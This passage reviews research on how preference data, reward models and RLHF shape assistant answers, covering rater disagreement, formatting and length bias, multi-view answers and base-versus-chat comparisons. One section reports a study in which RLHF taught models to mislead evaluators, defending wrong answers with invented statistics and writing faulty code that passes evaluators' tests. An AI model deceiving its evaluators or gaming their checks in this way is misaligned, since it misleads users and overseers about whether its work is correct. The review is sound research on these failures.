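When raters are split over two responses, a reward model should ideally give both responses similar scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether Bradley-Terry reward models do this. They trained two models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one on the majority's choice for each pair and the other on every individual rating. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher. A value of 0.5 would mean equal scores.

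| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all ratings | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most raters saw a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Raters divided | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Divided, significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the reward model trained on majority choices favoured one answer slightly more strongly when raters were divided than when they agreed. Training on every rating made the scores less extreme for all kinds of pairs, but the average scores for agreed and divided pairs remained almost the same (0.669 against 0.663). The HelpSteer2 models separated agreed from divided pairs a little better.

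Equal scores in the Bradley-Terry formula can represent an even split among raters, so the formula alone doesn't cause this. But a reward model is trained on each pair of answers only a few times and has to infer from the text whether people would disagree about which is better, and these models did not learn to do that.

If we treat the average of 0.663 as a single pair, it corresponds to a reward difference of 0.68. By the optimum formula, training at β = 0.1 would then multiply the odds of the higher-scoring response by about 870. The majority-trained model's 0.798 corresponds to a difference of 1.37, which would multiply the odds by more than 900,000. In either case, a model that had been about equally likely to give two responses that divided the raters would almost always give the higher-scoring one after training.

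As an alternative, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response, with a mean and a variance. A response that some people love and others dislike can therefore have a middling mean and a large variance. During training, a difference of less than 0.5 between two responses' predicted scores counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. The model learns to match the proportions of raters who gave each of these judgements.

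They then tested how well the models could identify divided pairs, measured by the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher "divided" score than a randomly chosen other pair. Guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. The mean-and-variance model reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and predicted raters' choices as accurately as the ordinary models. A variant that predicts how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2.

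These results are modest, and a developer who filtered training data this way would still miss many divided pairs. The method also only detects disagreement, so developers can use it to remove divided pairs or treat them separately. Rewarding a response for covering both sides takes a reward function designed for that purpose.

Disagreement should be more common when a question has more than one good answer. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models do worse on such questions. They drew 150 pairs of responses from six datasets and had three annotators decide whether each prompt had one correct answer or several. The annotators also estimated how many people out of ten would choose each response. The researchers then compared the averaged estimates with the predictions of a widely downloaded Open Assistant reward model.

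The correlation was 0.80 for the 44 prompts with a single correct answer and 0.57 for the 106 prompts with several. Part of the difference comes from the choice of datasets, since the prompts with several correct answers drew more heavily on two datasets that the reward model had not been trained on. Among the datasets it had been trained on, the correlations were 0.84 for prompts with a single correct answer and 0.69 for those with several. With samples this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9 percent of the time.

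The result is weak evidence that reward models are less reliable on open and multi-answer questions. Because it concerns the kind of question, it also doesn't show which response format reward models favour. A low correlation could come from a reward model that overrates responses that survey opinions or from one that overrates responses that give a verdict.

Padmakumar and colleagues also tried to make the reward model more sensitive to disagreement. They asked Llama-3 70B to judge each training pair ten times and converted the votes into a margin between 0 and 1. A unanimous vote gives a margin of 1, an 8 to 2 vote gives 0.6, and an even split gives 0. Training subtracts the margin from the difference in scores before calculating the loss, so the reward model has to separate the two responses further when the vote is more one-sided. The correlation for several-answer prompts rose from 0.57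 to 0.63, while the correlation for single-answer prompts hardly changed. But an evenly split pair still gets the ordinary loss, which pushes the chosen response's score above the other's.

### Layout and length

Raters tend to choose longer responses with more formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) analysed about 50,000 comparisons from LMSYS Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. The winning responses averaged 192 words, compared with 160 for the losing ones, and had more lists and bold text. The difference in length was larger in comparisons judged by GPT-4 on another benchmark, where winning responses averaged 325 words and losing ones 239.

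A stronger model may write responses that are both longer and better, so these figures do not prove that users like length or lists for their own sake. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it controls for length. In the Arena data, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset built around conversations about values, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered that chance by 48 points.

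A cleaner test changes the layout but keeps the content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses to strengthen one feature. To see what the rewriting itself had changed, they rewrote the result back into a plain version and compared the two rewrites. In one example, a sentence naming three benefits of exercise becomes a numbered list of the same benefits.

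Three people judged each of 100 such pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models. The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5 percent of pairs, and their scores differed from the majority's choice in only about 15 percent, so people usually preferred the structured version too. In the reward models' training data, annotators had also chosen the structured response in 65.5 percent of the pairs where only one response had a list.

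Human raters and reward models differ on other features. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' preferences differed from those of the human majority in more than half the pairs. Across all five features in the study (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the average correlation between a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Even if a developer and its raters both wanted less jargon, the developer could still train a model that used more.

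Very little data is enough to give a reward model a layout bias. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues started with a filtered version of UltraFeedback, a dataset with GPT-4's judgements, and removed the responses containing the patterns they wanted to study. A reward model trained on the remaining data chose a response with a list over the same response without one 51 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected with no bias. The researchers then added pairs in which the version with a list was always preferred.

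| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Win rate of the version with a list |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

Most of the change came in the first step, which took roughly a hundred pairs at most. One likely reason is that the added pairs differed only in the list, so the reward model could learn only about layout from them. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways at once. Bold text needed somewhat more data. Its win rate rose from 57.5 percent to 66 percent with 0.35 percent added data, and to 88 percent with 0.70 percent.

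The bias carried over to the assistants. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues used their reward models to label data for DPO, the trained models wrote more lists and bold text than the starting model, which already used a lot of both. This happened even with the reward model trained on the filtered data. Methods that repeatedly generate and score new responses during training, including standard RLHF, increased the bias more than a single round of DPO did. A model can gain reward more easily by adding a list than by improving the content.

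Developers can reduce the bias with little loss of accuracy. The same researchers trained a reward model with two outputs, one meant to measure quality and the other to capture the effect of layout. In the best version, the win rate for lists fell from 92.5 to 54 percent, and accuracy on an independent test of reward models stayed about the same. Deleting every pair with bold text or lists also removed the bias, but it discarded 57 percent of the data and made the reward model worse.

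These experiments are strong evidence that preference training can cause heavier formatting. They don't show that it teaches models to match formatting to the type of question, because neither *From Lists to Emojis* nor *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares settled questions with open ones.

### One answer or several

There is less evidence on whether raters prefer answers that give one view or several. A dataset can provide it only if some pairs contain one answer of each kind. If both responses to every question survey the arguments, the ratings can't show whether people would prefer a verdict. Movva and colleagues make this point about preference data in general, distinguishing the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express.

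The way developers generate responses affects how those responses differ. The PRISM dataset took responses from 21 models, and these responses vary widely in tone and in whether they engage with a question at all. For Community Alignment, researchers instructed a single model to write four responses expressing diverse values. Those responses differ more in content and less in style than PRISM's, even though raters for both datasets were instructed to start conversations about values.

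To find out which differences between responses matter, Movva and colleagues turned each response in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They trained a small network to represent each result with a few of 32 possible features. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much that feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, so the results mostly concern open questions.

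PRISM is the most informative dataset here because its raters discussed subjects such as abortion and religion. Responses that asserted definitive opinions had a win rate 8 percentage points lower, and those with a neutral, non-partisan tone had a win rate 9 points higher. But the win rate was 14 points lower for responses that declined to express an opinion on a controversial topic, and 11 points higher for those that gave substantive information when asked about abortion. Raters seem to have wanted responses that dealt with the subject without taking sides.

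Movva and colleagues conclude that PRISM raters prefer responses with multiple viewpoints. This is plausible, but the features they measured concern tone and whether a response commits to a position. A response could describe the history of abortion law neutrally without setting out anybody's position. The finding supports the claim that preference data can penalise one-sided answers to contested questions, but only indirectly supports the stronger claim that such data rewards covering more views.

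Other groups of raters had different preferences. In data from Reddit, where users voted on one another's replies, definitive answers had an advantage of 8 points. In Community Alignment, saying that the answer depended on individual preferences and circumstances changed the win rate by only 1 point. The choice of dataset could therefore make an assistant more opinionated or more even-handed. Many developers mix several datasets, and the conflicting preferences may then partly cancel out, or the larger dataset may have more influence.

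AI judges more clearly favour multi-view responses, at least when a request is ambiguous. Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted responses to underspecified prompts into those that asked for clarification and those that answered several possible interpretations. A language model judge gave the clarifying responses an average of 6.94 out of 10 and the multi-view responses 8.48.

This comparison covers two ways of avoiding a single answer, and neither was tested against a response that picked one interpretation. The multi-view responses may also have scored higher because they contained more useful text. In a smaller check, the researchers looked at 50 WildBench prompts that their distributional reward model had identified as especially divisive. On six ambiguous prompts, one of the competing models asked for clarification, and the model that asked lost five times. AI judgements now make up much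 of the open preference data, so this kind of bias could enter training directly.

The judges also picked winners too often when human raters disagreed. On MultiPref, a language model picked a winner in 73.8 percent of the pairs that divided human raters, compared with 73.1 percent of those on which they agreed and 42.6 percent of those that most people considered tied. Under such a judge, an assistant can lose consistently even if half of users like its format, and its developer might wrongly conclude that the format is worse.

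Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models tended to score vague responses higher when people chose specific ones. They define a vague response as one that makes many general claims instead of a few specific ones. For example, a vague answer about exercise mentions weight, body composition, health and well-being, while a specific one explains how exercise reduces fat around the organs and thereby lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The test questions were mostly about research on language technology, where users rarely need a broad answer.

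A response that names six positions on a contested question without explaining any has a similar weakness. The study did not test such questions, but if the bias extends to them, reward models would encourage broader surveys than people find useful. The researchers suggest that raters may penalise vague claims less in training data because such claims are hard to prove wrong. Fine-tuning the reward models on pairs in which the vaguer response loses cut their disagreement with people by 22.8 percentage points, so suitable data can correct this bias.

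### Settled questions that raters cannot easily check

Raters who can't check an answer may judge it by its manner. Movva and colleagues found that in the HH-RLHF data, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question were 14 percentage points less likely to be preferred. Giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised a response's chances by 7 points.

Raters may have been right to mark down many of these responses, because the feature combines honest uncertainty with evasion. The risk is that a model learns to avoid both. Movva and colleagues connect their result with Zhou and colleagues' (2024) finding that training on HH-RLHF made models more overconfident. Their analysis supports this connection but doesn't test it on settled questions, which it excluded.

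*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a direct test on questions that have settled answers. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. They then applied RLHF with one of two reward models, one trained on ratings of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Arena. They ran a similar experiment with a 7-billion-parameter programming model.

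For each task, people evaluated responses to 250 questions without knowing whether the model had gone through RLHF. They had three minutes for a question about a passage and ten minutes for a program, and they earned more for correct judgements. The rate of false approval in the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | False approval before RLHF | False approval after RLHF |
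|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward from Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved after RLHF. The passage model defended wrong answers more consistently and supported them with selected or invented evidence, including made-up statistics. The programming model learned to write faulty programs that passed the tests evaluators tended to write.

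When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often. The problem came from rewarding what looked correct to someone with limited means of checking, so reinforcement learning itself is unlikely to have been responsible.

The experiment has limited bearing on format. The passage model had to commit to one answer both before and after training, so the experiment can't show that RLHF turns hedged responses into confident ones. It does show that a single, well-argued answer isn't evidence that preference training has made a model more accurate. The models are small and date from 2023, and people with more time might have caught more of the errors.

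Some of these faults begin with the reward model rather than the raters. In the later experiments of Bharadwaj and colleagues, people often rejected jargon and vagueness that reward models scored highly. An assistant could have learned to sound authoritative without being informative because raters were fooled, or because the reward model exaggerated a weak pattern in their sensible judgements. Better-informed raters would help in the first case, and a better reward model in the second.

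### Preferences formed while rating

The raters behind all of these data may have no settled view about how an assistant should format its responses, and may form a preference only when asked to choose between two examples. Their choices would then depend on how the question was asked, what the other response in the pair was, and which difference they happened to notice.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found a much stronger association between structure and human choice in their edited pairs than in ordinary training pairs. They suggest that people noticed the layout more when little else differed. The result is consistent with the idea that preferences for structure depend on which answers are being compared, but it doesn't prove it, because the two sets of ratings also came from different people and prompts.

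Raters' explanations are only a partial check. Some Community Alignment raters explained why they had chosen a response. A language model judged that 60.4 percent of these explanations matched at least one of the features Movva and colleagues identified in that pair, compared with 33.3 percent for features picked at random from those absent from the pair. Raters may have named the most obvious difference after making their choice.

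The same dataset provides evidence against the strongest form of the objection. Movva and colleagues found that individual raters differed most in whether they preferred paragraphs or lists. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18 percent preferred paragraphs. Knowing a person's choices in up to 16 conversations improved predictions of their choices in other conversations. The gain was small, about one percentage point on a standard measure of accuracy, but statistically reliable. If people made up their layout preferences afresh each time, their earlier choices would not have helped.

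This consistency concerns layout and may not extend to the number of views an answer presents. Someone may know from experience that they dislike bullet points but not know whether they want an assistant to take a position on abortion. A more direct test would be to show people the same pair of answers again after several weeks and check whether they made the same choice. The agreement figures for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 don't measure this, because they compare one person with another.

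When a rater formed a preference doesn't change its effect on a model's behaviour, because training adjusts the model to the recorded choice even if the rater would have chosen differently a minute later. The timing matters more when judging whether the resulting format suits users. A paid rater comparing two replies about necklaces may choose the longer one because it looks more thorough beside the other. Someone who has to buy a present that afternoon sees only one reply, and may just want to know whether to buy gold or silver.

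## Base and chat models compared on contested questions

Raters' preferences suggest what an assistant might learn, but only comparing models before and after training shows what changed. Lake and colleagues did this for contested questions and found that training makes a model's responses to the same question more similar, while each response covers more material.

The main comparison is between Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter base model that Meta released in 2023, and its chat version, Llama 2 Chat. A third condition uses the base model with a few example conversations in its prompt. Some tests also include Mistral 7B, its Instruct version, and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

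### Questions on which web pages disagree

Most of the questions (434) come from ConflictingQA. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) built this dataset for *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* to find out which web pages sway a model that reads conflicting evidence. They had GPT-4 propose topics, such as oncology and robotics, and write yes-or-no questions on each. They then searched Google for pages supporting either answer. Typical questions are whether antidepressants work better than a placebo, whether older people need less sleep and whether nuclear power can solve climate change.

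The dataset is meant to contain questions that web pages answer in conflicting ways, which can happen even when the evidence is not divided. The question about dinosaurs on Noah's ark qualifies, as do "Is Pluto a planet?" and "Does the entropy of the universe always increase?", although a textbook would answer either of these two in a sentence or two. Wan and colleagues had 238 questions left after filtering for their own tests with Llama 2 Chat, so the set of 434 may include some with few opposing pages.

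The second dataset, LIMA-OE, has only 50 questions. Lake and colleagues picked them by hand from LIMA, a collection of prompts from forums such as Reddit and from LIMA's own creators. They left out tasks like coding and summarising. Most of the questions are requests for advice, explanation or taste, such as "Who is the greatest woman in history?" and "How can I improve my time management skills?", and few divide people into two opposing sides.

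### Longer answers that resemble one another

The researchers gave the base model each question under the heading "Query" and let it continue under the heading "Answer", with no instructions. They drew five responses per question from each model. To measure how similar the five were, they reduced each response to its set of word stems, leaving out common words like "the". For every pair of responses, they then divided the number of stems that appear in both by the number that appear in either. If one response has the stems for air, clean and city, and another has air, city, shop and trade, they share two stems out of five and score 0.4. The average over all pairs is the self-similarity. GPT-4 scored the quality of the responses from 1 to 5.

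| Model | Dataset | Mean length in words | Self-similarity | Helpfulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | ConflictingQA | 37 | 0.17 | 2.21 | 2.30 |
| Llama 2 base with examples | ConflictingQA | 203 | 0.23 | 4.00 | 3.64 |
| Llama 2 Chat | ConflictingQA | 412 | 0.36 | 4.78 | 4.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | ConflictingQA | 98 | 0.45 | 4.37 | 4.65 |
| Llama 2 base | LIMA-OE | 149 | 0.11 | 3.08 | 3.43 |
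| Llama 2 base with examples | LIMA-OE | 261 | 0.24 | 4.34 | 4.56 |
| Llama 2 Chat | LIMA-OE | 552 | 0.34 | 4.94 | 4.62 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | LIMA-OE | 355 | 0.36 | 4.90 | 4.92 |

On ConflictingQA, the chat model's answers are eleven times as long as the base model's and about twice as self-similar. The base model's answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which squares each next-token probability and rescales the results. For example, if the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, the adjusted probabilities are 69 and 31 percent. The base model's answers would therefore vary more at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

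Responses with similar wording can still take different stances, so Lake and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the stance of every response to ConflictingQA. The labels were "yes", "no", "both" for a response with information from either side, and "other" for one that was off topic or gave no answer. GPT-4 labeled 2,170 responses per model, five for each of the 434 questions. Most of the base model's responses were "yes" or "no" and relatively few were "both", while most of the chat model's were "both". Adding examples to the base model's prompt also shifted its responses towards "both".

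They then used entropy to measure how consistent the five stances on each question were. Entropy is −Σ p ln(p), where p is the share of responses with each label. Five responses can be split among four labels in only six patterns of counts.

| Pattern of labels | Example | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | five "both" | 0 |
| 4 + 1 | four "both", one "no" | 0.50 |
| 3 + 2 | three "yes", two "no" | 0.67 |
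| 3 + 1 + 1 | three "yes", one "no", one "other" | 0.95 |
| 2 + 2 + 1 | two "yes", two "no", one "both" | 1.05 |
| 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 | two "yes" and one of each other label | 1.33 |

Llama 2 Chat's entropy was much lower than the base model's, and adding examples to the base model's prompt lowered its entropy too. The stance labels show that the chat model had settled on the two-sided answer. Entropy alone could not show this, because a model that always says yes would have zero entropy.

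The evidence shows that the chat model lost variation across samples. This supports a looser version of Lake and colleagues' claim that the change is a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism. Distributional pluralism, as Sorensen and colleagues define it, requires a model's answers to match the proportions in some population, and nobody compared the base model's yes and no answers with a survey.

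The stance labels show that Llama 2 Chat gave more multi-view responses, but not how completely those responses covered the range of views. A response is labeled "both" if it includes something from each side, whereas Overton pluralism requires every reasonable answer. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025) notes that even a neutral answer may leave out or misrepresent minority perspectives.

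A muddled answer may also be labelled "both". When asked whether the entropy of the universe always increases, Llama 2 Chat wrote that it does, then concluded that it "does not necessarily always increase". GPT-4 was instructed to ignore factual accuracy when labelling stances, so it had no basis for distinguishing a contradiction like this from a fair account of two positions. The number of "both" labels that arose this way is unknown.

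### What the chat model leaves out

If the chat model's answers vary less, it may have dropped some that people would want. Lake and colleagues looked for such losses by comparing several base model responses with a chat model response to the same question. In their example, the question is what medicine to take for a cold. One base response recommends common painkillers, another recommends a hot bath, fluids and rest, and a third warns against antibiotics. A fourth explains how drugs are classified, and the last is a fragment of computer code listing doses. The chat model's single response lists types of medicine and home remedies and warns against antibiotics. It leaves out the code, which few people with a cold would find useful.

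To test this more widely, the researchers scored how much of each base response the chat response covered. They calculated lexical coverage the same way as self-similarity, but compared one response from each model. For semantic coverage, GPT-4 rated how much of the base response's information also appeared in the chat response, on a five-point scale from none to all. GPT-4 separately rated how helpful the base response was.

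Base responses with low coverage also tended to get low helpfulness ratings, and the helpful ones mostly repeated what was in the chat response. When given examples, the base model wrote better responses, which overlapped more with the chat model's. Lake and colleagues conclude that the loss of variation comes mainly from dropping unhelpful material and merging the useful parts.

Lexical coverage is weak evidence for this because it penalizes short responses. Suppose a base response has 15 distinct stems and all of them appear among the 150 in the chat response. The score is only 15/150, or 0.1, even though nothing is missing. Short responses also tend to be unhelpful, so low coverage and low helpfulness would go together even if the chat model left nothing out. Semantic coverage avoids this problem and shows the same pattern, so the conclusion depends mostly on GPT-4's judgement.

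GPT-4 may not be a neutral judge. If it rates brief, one-sided answers as unhelpful, its ratings will understate whatever is lost when the chat model avoids giving a verdict. Lake and colleagues checked a small sample of the quality ratings and generally agreed with GPT-4's ranking of the responses. They did not ask whether people who wanted a recommendation missed having one.

The coverage results also come only from LIMA-OE, and the stance results only from ConflictingQA. One list of advice about colds or time management can fairly clearly include the content of several shorter answers. But on a contested question, someone who argues for one side may give reasons that a balanced summary reduces to half a sentence. The study shows that the chat model mentions both sides of such questions, but it doesn't measure how much of each side's case the model's answers include.

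### Drawing similar answers from the base model

Lake and colleagues next asked whether training had added anything that the base model could not already produce. They used in-context alignment, which puts examples of good answers in the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. They started from a version called URIAL. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced URIAL and reported that as few as three fixed examples and a carefully written instruction could make a base model behave much like an assistant.

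Under the instruction, the model should be socially responsible and give helpful, honest, well-structured and detailed answers, but it may decline some controversial topics. In the first example, the assistant refuses to suggest ways of torturing a friend who stole money. In the second, it lists lawful ways to get a confession from a suspect, and in the third, it lists kinds of renewable energy.

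None of these examples sets out two sides of a yes-or-no question, but the prompt still moved the base model towards "both". This is probably the study's best evidence that a model can adopt the two-sided format without any rater rewarding it. The base model's training text seems to link detailed, responsible answers with balance, so a prompt that asks for such answers also makes balanced ones more likely. The instruction's request for detail or its caution about controversy could have contributed to the shift, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

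The researchers then tried to make the base model imitate Llama 2 Chat more closely. In some prompts, they replaced the human-written example answers with the chat model's own answers to fixed questions, random questions, or the questions most like the test question. The most informative prompt also included GPT-4's two- or three-sentence summary of the chat model's answer to the test question. The table gives the word-stem similarity between the base model's five responses and one chat response, for the closest of the five and on average.

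| Prompt for Llama 2 base | ConflictingQA, closest | ConflictingQA, average | LIMA-OE, closest | LIMA-OE, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Fixed examples, human answers | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Fixed examples, chat answers | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Random examples, chat answers | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Similar examples, chat answers | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
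| Fixed examples, chat answers and summaries | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 Chat against itself | – | 0.36 | – | 0.34 |

Lake and colleagues conclude that the base model can match the chat model about as well as the chat model matches itself, because the base model's closest response under the summary prompt scores 0.33 on LIMA-OE and the chat model's self-similarity is 0.34. That comparison favours the base model, since it uses the best of the base model's five attempts but an average for the chat model. When both are averaged, the base model scores 0.28 against 0.34 on LIMA-OE and 0.25 against 0.36 on ConflictingQA. Mistral's base model comes closer, with 0.31 against 0.29 on LIMA-OE and 0.29 against 0.35 on ConflictingQA.

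The summary also contains much of the answer. If it includes the fact that a response covers both sides, the prompt has already supplied that format. Success with this prompt shows that the base model can write such an answer when told what to put in it, which is a weaker result than showing that it would do so from examples alone.

The simpler prompts are better evidence about format. Three human-written examples raise the average similarity on ConflictingQA from 0.04 to 0.20, halfway to the chat model's 0.36. Using the chat model's own answers instead adds little, and random examples work as well as similar ones. The base model therefore seems to pick up the examples' style of answering more than their subject matter. Given the human-written examples, it even copied their pleasantries, beginning its answer about Pluto with "Hi there!" and ending by inviting further questions.

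Shared vocabulary is a crude guide to whether two answers agree. On the entropy question, the base model with a summary scored 0.50 for similarity to the chat response, well above the chat model's average similarity to itself. But the base model answered with a plain yes throughout, while the chat model concluded that entropy does not necessarily always increase.

Lake and colleagues tried to check how closely the base model's responses matched the chat model's by having GPT-4 rate 30 pairs per dataset from 0 (little in common) to 2 (a match in content and format). Responses from the summary prompt averaged 1.73 on LIMA-OE and 1.40 on ConflictingQA. The base model therefore imitated the chat model less successfully on contested questions, where it more often departed from the chat model's style.

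### The superficial alignment hypothesis

These results bear on the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in the paper that introduced LIMA. It holds that a model acquires nearly all of its knowledge and abilities while learning to continue text, and that later training mainly teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with users. The paper supported this with a model whose later training used only 1,000 example answers. According to an expert's summary in *OpenScholar* (2024), a paper on answering questions from scientific literature, people judged this model's responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases. They preferred GPT-4's in the other 57 percent, but 1,000 examples is very little training.

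For contested questions, the hypothesis suggests that preference training selects an existing two-sided format rather than creating one. The optimum formula is consistent with this because it only rescales the probabilities that responses already have. Llama 2's base model sometimes gave both sides without being shown any examples, so the format was available before preference training.

Selection can still have a large effect on users. The base model usually answers a contested question with a yes or a no, while the chat model usually gives both sides. If preference training caused this difference, it changed the answers users get, even though the base model could have written either kind. The hypothesis is about where the ability to write these answers comes from, and doesn't specify which stage of training determines the one the model gives.

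*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that vague terms have hindered the debate. Supporters of the hypothesis variously point to how little data adaptation takes, how few parameters change, or, like Lake and colleagues, what prompting alone can achieve. The paper replaces these with a single measure based on the length of the program needed to adapt a model to a task, and finds that a few kilobytes are often enough.

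The URIAL prompt is only a few kilobytes of text, so the two findings are consistent. But a short instruction can change an answer completely. "Give both sides" and "give a verdict" are each three words long, and a user would notice at once which one the model had followed. A change that takes little information to specify is superficial in the technical sense, but it can still determine whether an answer is useful.

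*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found limits to the hypothesis. It added only the superficial part of alignment to a base model and compared the result with the fully aligned model. The superficial part accounted for much of the improvement, but a gap remained, especially on GSM (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions).

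The questions in these two tests have checkable answers. On settled questions like these, training may do more than select a format, since a model that has learned to state one answer confidently still has to find the right one. The hypothesis seems more plausible as an explanation of why assistants survey opinions than of why they get facts right.

### Length as a rival explanation

The extra views could be a side effect of length. A 412-word answer has far more room for a second side than a 37-word one, and raters and reward models often favour longer answers. Training could therefore have taught the model to write more without teaching it anything specific about contested questions, and the stance labels would look the same.

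Length could also inflate self-similarity. Suppose the model picks the word stems for each response at random from a pool of 300 relevant to the question. Two responses with 20 stems each would have an expected similarity of about 20/(600 − 20), or 0.03, while two with 150 stems each would have about 150/(600 − 150), or 0.33. The longer responses would score about ten times as high, even though the model chose words the same way.

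Results from the other models in the study show that length doesn't fully explain the loss of variation. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers on ConflictingQA average 98 words, less than a quarter of the length of Llama 2 Chat's, but their self-similarity is higher (0.45 against 0.36). Answers from Mistral's base model are about as long as GPT-3.5 Turbo's, at 103 words, but their self-similarity is only 0.17.

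The results are more mixed when Mistral's own versions are compared at similar lengths. On ConflictingQA, training made the responses more uniform than prompting did. Mistral Instruct averages 178 words and a self-similarity of 0.35, while the base model, prompted with three similar examples of Instruct's answers, averages 171 words and 0.28. On LIMA-OE, the Instruct model was no more uniform than the prompted base model. It averages 392 words and 0.29, compared with 341 words and 0.30 for the base model.

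These comparisons concern wording. The study has no equal-length comparison for stance, so most of the increase in "both" may have come from longer answers. But a two-sided answer can be short. "Probably, because the air would be cleaner, though some shops would lose trade" covers both sides of the question about cars in 13 words. Limiting every model to 50 words and labeling the stances again would test whether length matters. If the chat model still gave both sides much more often than the base model, length could not be the reason.

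On ConflictingQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4.65 for factuality with 98 words, while Llama 2 Chat scored 4.26 with 412. Llama 2 Chat scored higher for depth, at 4.48 against 3.08. A model that makes more claims has more chances to be wrong, so a survey of a disputed subject can be both more thorough and less accurate than a short reply.

### Attributing the change to preference training

Llama 2 Chat went through both SFT and RLHF, but Lake and colleagues compared only the base model and the final chat model. The chat model's two-sided answers could come from the example responses used in SFT, from the reward model used in RLHF, or from both. The URIAL results make SFT hard to dismiss as a source, because a base model that changes its format after reading three examples could surely learn the same format from thousands. Separating the effects of the two stages requires a model saved after SFT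 and before RLHF.

The choice of models also limits how far the result extends. All the base models in the study have about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers warn that larger models or more alignment data might produce different behaviour. The Llama 2 comparison shows the shift in one early chat model, but current assistants go through a longer training process and may give both sides for a different reason.

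The largest gap in the evidence is that Lake and colleagues did not test whether Llama 2 Chat gives a single answer when a question is settled. They chose both datasets because they expected the questions to have more than one valid answer, and they explicitly excluded tasks like mathematics. The increase in "both" could therefore reflect a general habit of answering that way, even on settled questions.

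The Pluto question may show what such a habit looks like. The base model's answer was five words stating that Pluto is not a planet. Llama 2 Chat's answer opened by describing the matter as a topic of debate among astronomers, gave the official definition in the second sentence, and stated in the third that Pluto doesn't meet it. Near the end, it mentioned the astronomers who disagree again. That answer is accurate, and some readers would welcome the history, but someone who only wanted to settle a quiz question would have preferred the five words. This is a single example, which the researchers chose to illustrate similarity, and they did not count the near-settled questions in ConflictingQA separately.

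## Which training stage changes the answers

The developers of several open models publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each training stage. Three studies have used these checkpoints to find out when a model's responses to the same question become more alike. All three measure variation across samples, so they cover only one of the three meanings of "format".

### Three lines from one base model

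Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied three lines of models trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base model in Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples generated by two other models. The Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT stage used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For the RL-Zero line, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO, in six versions with different rewards.

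The researchers tested 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, including school mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and conversations about values. They drew 16 responses to each prompt and deleted the Think models' reasoning before comparing the responses, so the results cover only the final answers.

Their main measure uses embeddings. A separate network turns each response into a list of numbers, and responses with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point the same way. The embedding score is 1 minus the average similarity over all 120 pairs that 16 responses can form. If three responses had pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score would be 0.2.

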